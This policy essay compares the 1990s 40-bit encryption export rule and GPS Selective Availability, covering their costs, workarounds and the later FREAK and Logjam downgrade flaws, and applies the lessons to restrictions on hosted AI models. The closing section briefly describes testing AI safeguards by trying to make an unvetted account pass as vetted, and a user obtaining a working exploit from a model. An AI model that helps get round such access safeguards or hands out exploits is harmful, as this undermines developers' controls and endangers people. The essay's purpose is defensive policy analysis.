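Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number stored as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If the method has no hidden shortcut, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. On average, an eavesdropper finds the right one after trying half of them. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how long this would take with chips on sale in late 1995. One chip, costing about $400 on a card that fitted an ordinary computer, could test 30 million keys a second:

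- Keys to try: 2³⁹ ≈ 550 billion
- Time: 550 billion ÷ 30 million per second ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours

Several chips can share the search, so a $10,000 set-up with 25 chips would find the key in about 12 minutes. The table shows how long the same set-up would take to find longer keys. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a 128-bit key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
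|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About a year and a half |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 7 × 10²¹ years |

A computer needs little more work to encrypt with a 128-bit key than with a 40-bit one. Companies therefore had little reason to sell products with short keys except to comply with the law.

### The 40-bit export rule

The US government treated most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it, though Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the department agreed with the software industry in 1992 to ease the rules for two encryption methods, RC2 and RC4, if their keys had no more than 40 bits. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on how exports would affect national security.

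The rule was a compromise that gave foreign customers some protection but left the NSA able to break it. This worked only while the NSA had far more computing power than anyone else who might want to read the messages, and that advantage did not last. By the end of 1995, two French graduate students had recovered a 40-bit key used by the Netscape web browser in a few days, at no cost, using idle computers at their school.

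In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit encryption key in 56 hours, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 92 billion keys a second. At that speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

Export-grade encryption with a 40-bit key was still slightly better than no encryption. Blaze and colleagues estimated that someone who kept a chip busy for three years would pay about eight cents for each key it found. Reading a million messages with different keys would therefore cost about $80,000, which might deter a casual snoop. But a thief looking for one valuable trade secret would hardly notice the expense, so the encryption was least useful for the messages that most needed protection.

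### How the government relaxed the rule

In October 1996 the Clinton administration moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to develop a "key recovery" system within two years. In such a system, a third party keeps a spare key that police can use to read messages. Businesses and privacy groups worried about who would hold the keys and who could get them. The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998, the same year that the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed how weak 56-bit encryption was.

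The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, updated in January 2001, sets out the main arguments. The software industry said that foreign companies were already selling strong encryption and that making separate products for domestic and foreign customers was impractical. The government replied that it should not help encryption spread, even if people could get it elsewhere. The arms export law allowed officials to refuse a licence without considering whether foreign alternatives were available.

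The government's reply has some merit. Many people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak American products may have kept a lot of foreign messages readable. But careful spies and criminals had good reason to look for stronger products, and ordinary customers might not have known the difference. The rule's intelligence value is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the drawbacks.

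The Commerce Department largely dropped the key-length limits on 14 January 2000. The new rule, published in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000), let companies export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Restrictions remained on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

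The rule also limited delays by letting exporters ship to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete request, unless the agency told them otherwise. This default favoured exporters, which was reasonable because the product's restrictions had already lost most of their purpose.

### The weakness that remained

A browser and a website start each secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method, using a standard called TLS, which replaced an earlier one called SSL. The designers of these standards included deliberately weak options to comply with the export rule. The legal reason for those options disappeared in 2000, but many websites kept supporting them so that old software could still connect.

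In 2015 researchers described two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker on the network force some modern connections to use export-grade keys. These were 512-bit public keys, which help set up a connection. Their length isn't comparable with the lengths above, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against public keys, which therefore need to be much longer. Researchers first broke a public key of this size in 1999.

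*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes FREAK and reports an estimate, based on scans of the whole internet, that more than 25% of secure web servers still supported the export keys. Most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers were vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), an updated version of the 2015 Logjam paper, found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to Logjam, as were 3.4% of all secure servers with certificates that browsers trusted.

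A third flaw, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It affected 25% of popular sites, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by Nadia Heninger, one of the Logjam researchers.

Besides the export rule, FREAK depended on programming mistakes in browsers, and Logjam on a flaw in the design of TLS. Website owners could also have switched off the weak options at any time after 2000. But without those options, neither flaw would have given attackers a weak key to break. The figures measure only how many sites were exposed, so they don't show how many criminals took advantage or how much damage the flaws caused.

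The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), one of the Logjam researchers concludes that the rules directly harmed users of modern encryption. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short keys, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring them.

### Civilian GPS

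GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out its location from how long the signals take to arrive. The US Defense Department built the system for military use, and authorised users could decrypt a more precise signal, as the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains. The operators deliberately degraded the signal for everyone else under a policy called Selective Availability.

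The operators altered the satellites' orbit data and varied their clocks, according to Leick's *Letter from the Editor*. The aim was to deny precise positions to hostile forces. Even a clock error of a ten-millionth of a second makes a satellite seem about 30 metres nearer or farther away, because a radio signal travels that far in that time.

President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, at midnight on 1 May 2000. Officials expected the change to improve civilian accuracy from within 100 metres to within 20, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a government page. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* shows that 95% of readings at one Kentucky station fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The station used specialised equipment, so a hiker's receiver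 would probably have been less accurate on both days.

The degraded GPS signal was good enough for many purposes. A ship in the open ocean can usually tolerate an error of 100 metres, and GPS was already popular with hikers and hunters. About a year before satellite navigation became common in cars, the market was worth more than $8 billion. But a car's reported position could be off by a block or two, and a rail company couldn't tell which wagon was which in a crowded yard. Emergency crews couldn't always tell which side of a divided motorway a caller was on.

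### How users restored the accuracy

People who needed more precision could get it from differential GPS while the degradation was still in force. This method uses a station whose exact position is known. The station compares that position with the one GPS gives and broadcasts a correction. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can apply the same correction.

The US Defense Department deliberately added error to civilian GPS signals, while the Coast Guard ran a network of stations that corrected it for shipping. The Transportation Department was extending this network inland to give an accuracy of 1–3 metres. By May 2000, 34 countries had their own networks.

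To use the correction, users had to buy extra equipment and stay within range of a station. Government agencies paid as well, because some staff who managed forests and wetlands needed correction equipment or tightly controlled military receivers. A hostile force could use a public correction signal or set up its own station, so the degradation couldn't reliably deny accuracy to a well-equipped opponent, though it may still have hindered forces far from any station.

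### Why the government ended the degradation

In March 1996 Clinton promised to stop degrading GPS signals by 2006 and, starting in 2000, to review each year whether to continue. He ended the practice in 2000, the first year of those reviews. His *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) cited threat assessments that found stopping would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could block GPS signals in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade them everywhere.

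Foreign competition may also have been a reason. On the day of the announcement, the space news site SpaceRef mentioned Russia's GLONASS satellites as a potential rival. In his statement, Clinton gave civilian benefits and the new military methods as the reasons, so it is unclear how much competition mattered.

The government turned off Selective Availability on every GPS satellite at almost the same time, and existing receivers became more accurate without modification. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the government had no intention of using it again. But the satellites could still degrade their signals, which worried civilian users. *Selective Availability* records that in September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

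### Comparing the two restrictions

| | Export-grade encryption | Degraded GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Did the product still serve its users? | Barely, because even amateurs could break it | Yes for rough navigation, poorly for tasks that needed precision |
| Could people get around the restriction? | Yes, with strong foreign products | Yes, with correction signals near a station |
| Who bore the cost? | Foreign customers and US software companies, then web users everywhere | Civilian users and government agencies that needed precision |
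| How long did the effects last? | At least 15 years after the rule was relaxed | The error disappeared within minutes, though doubt about its return lasted for years |

The restrictions on encryption and GPS differed mainly in what they took away. People buy encryption to keep secrets from determined eavesdroppers, which a 40-bit key couldn't do. GPS has many separate uses, and an error of 100 metres spoiled only some of them. In the net benefit formula, k, the share of the value that remained, was close to zero for valuable secrets and much higher for civilian navigation.

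Foreign products and workarounds weaken the case for a restriction, as in the dispute over Fable 5, but they also reduce the burden on honest users who can turn to them. An approver should therefore check who can use each alternative. A GPS correction signal was available to ships near the coast but not to drivers far from any station. The people most likely to seek out strong foreign encryption included those the NSA most wanted to monitor.

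A restriction can still be useful when a workaround exists. Correction equipment cost money, and even a modest cost can stop a careless attacker. But the approver should count only the resulting delay as the benefit, because the restriction no longer blocks access to the ability completely.

### What applies to hosted AI models

A hosted model is like GPS in that its operator can change the restrictions centrally. Published weights are more like exported software, since old copies remain in use.

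A restriction can have lasting effects even when the developer controls the model centrally. A company may write software that sends blocked requests to a particular fallback model, then leave that software unchanged after the developer lifts the restriction. Its employees would keep using the weaker model for no reason. When a restriction ends, the developer should tell API customers what to change and set a date for removing the old settings.

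FREAK and Logjam also show the danger of running a strong and a weak version of a protection side by side. Attackers didn't have to break the strong encryption if they could force a connection to use the weak encryption. Trusted-access schemes carry a similar risk, so testers should attack each set of safeguards directly and also try to make the system treat an unvetted account as a vetted one.

A developer can also be more precise than the GPS operators, who had to degrade the signal for everyone or no one. It can loosen restrictions on one kind of request for one group of users without changing anything else. An approver therefore needs a better reason for a blanket restriction on a hosted model than the military had for one on GPS.

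The comparison with GPS is weaker when it comes to substitutes. Few countries could afford to launch their own navigation satellites, but several companies build frontier models, and some publish their weights. A restriction on one hosted model could become pointless within months if similar models are available elsewhere, so the approver should check for alternatives more than once a year.

The effects of an AI restriction are also harder to see. Anyone at a known location could measure the error deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, or calculate how many keys 40-bit export encryption allowed. A classifier may disrupt one task and leave a similar one unaffected, and the developer can change it without telling users. An approval should therefore require the developer to notify users of any change that affects their work.

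A developer can't undo every harm by tightening its safeguards. Blocking a GPS signal stops a receiver from calculating new positions, but someone who has already obtained a working exploit from an AI model can keep using it after losing access. A developer with central control can therefore correct a restriction that is too strict more easily than it can recover from one that was too loose.
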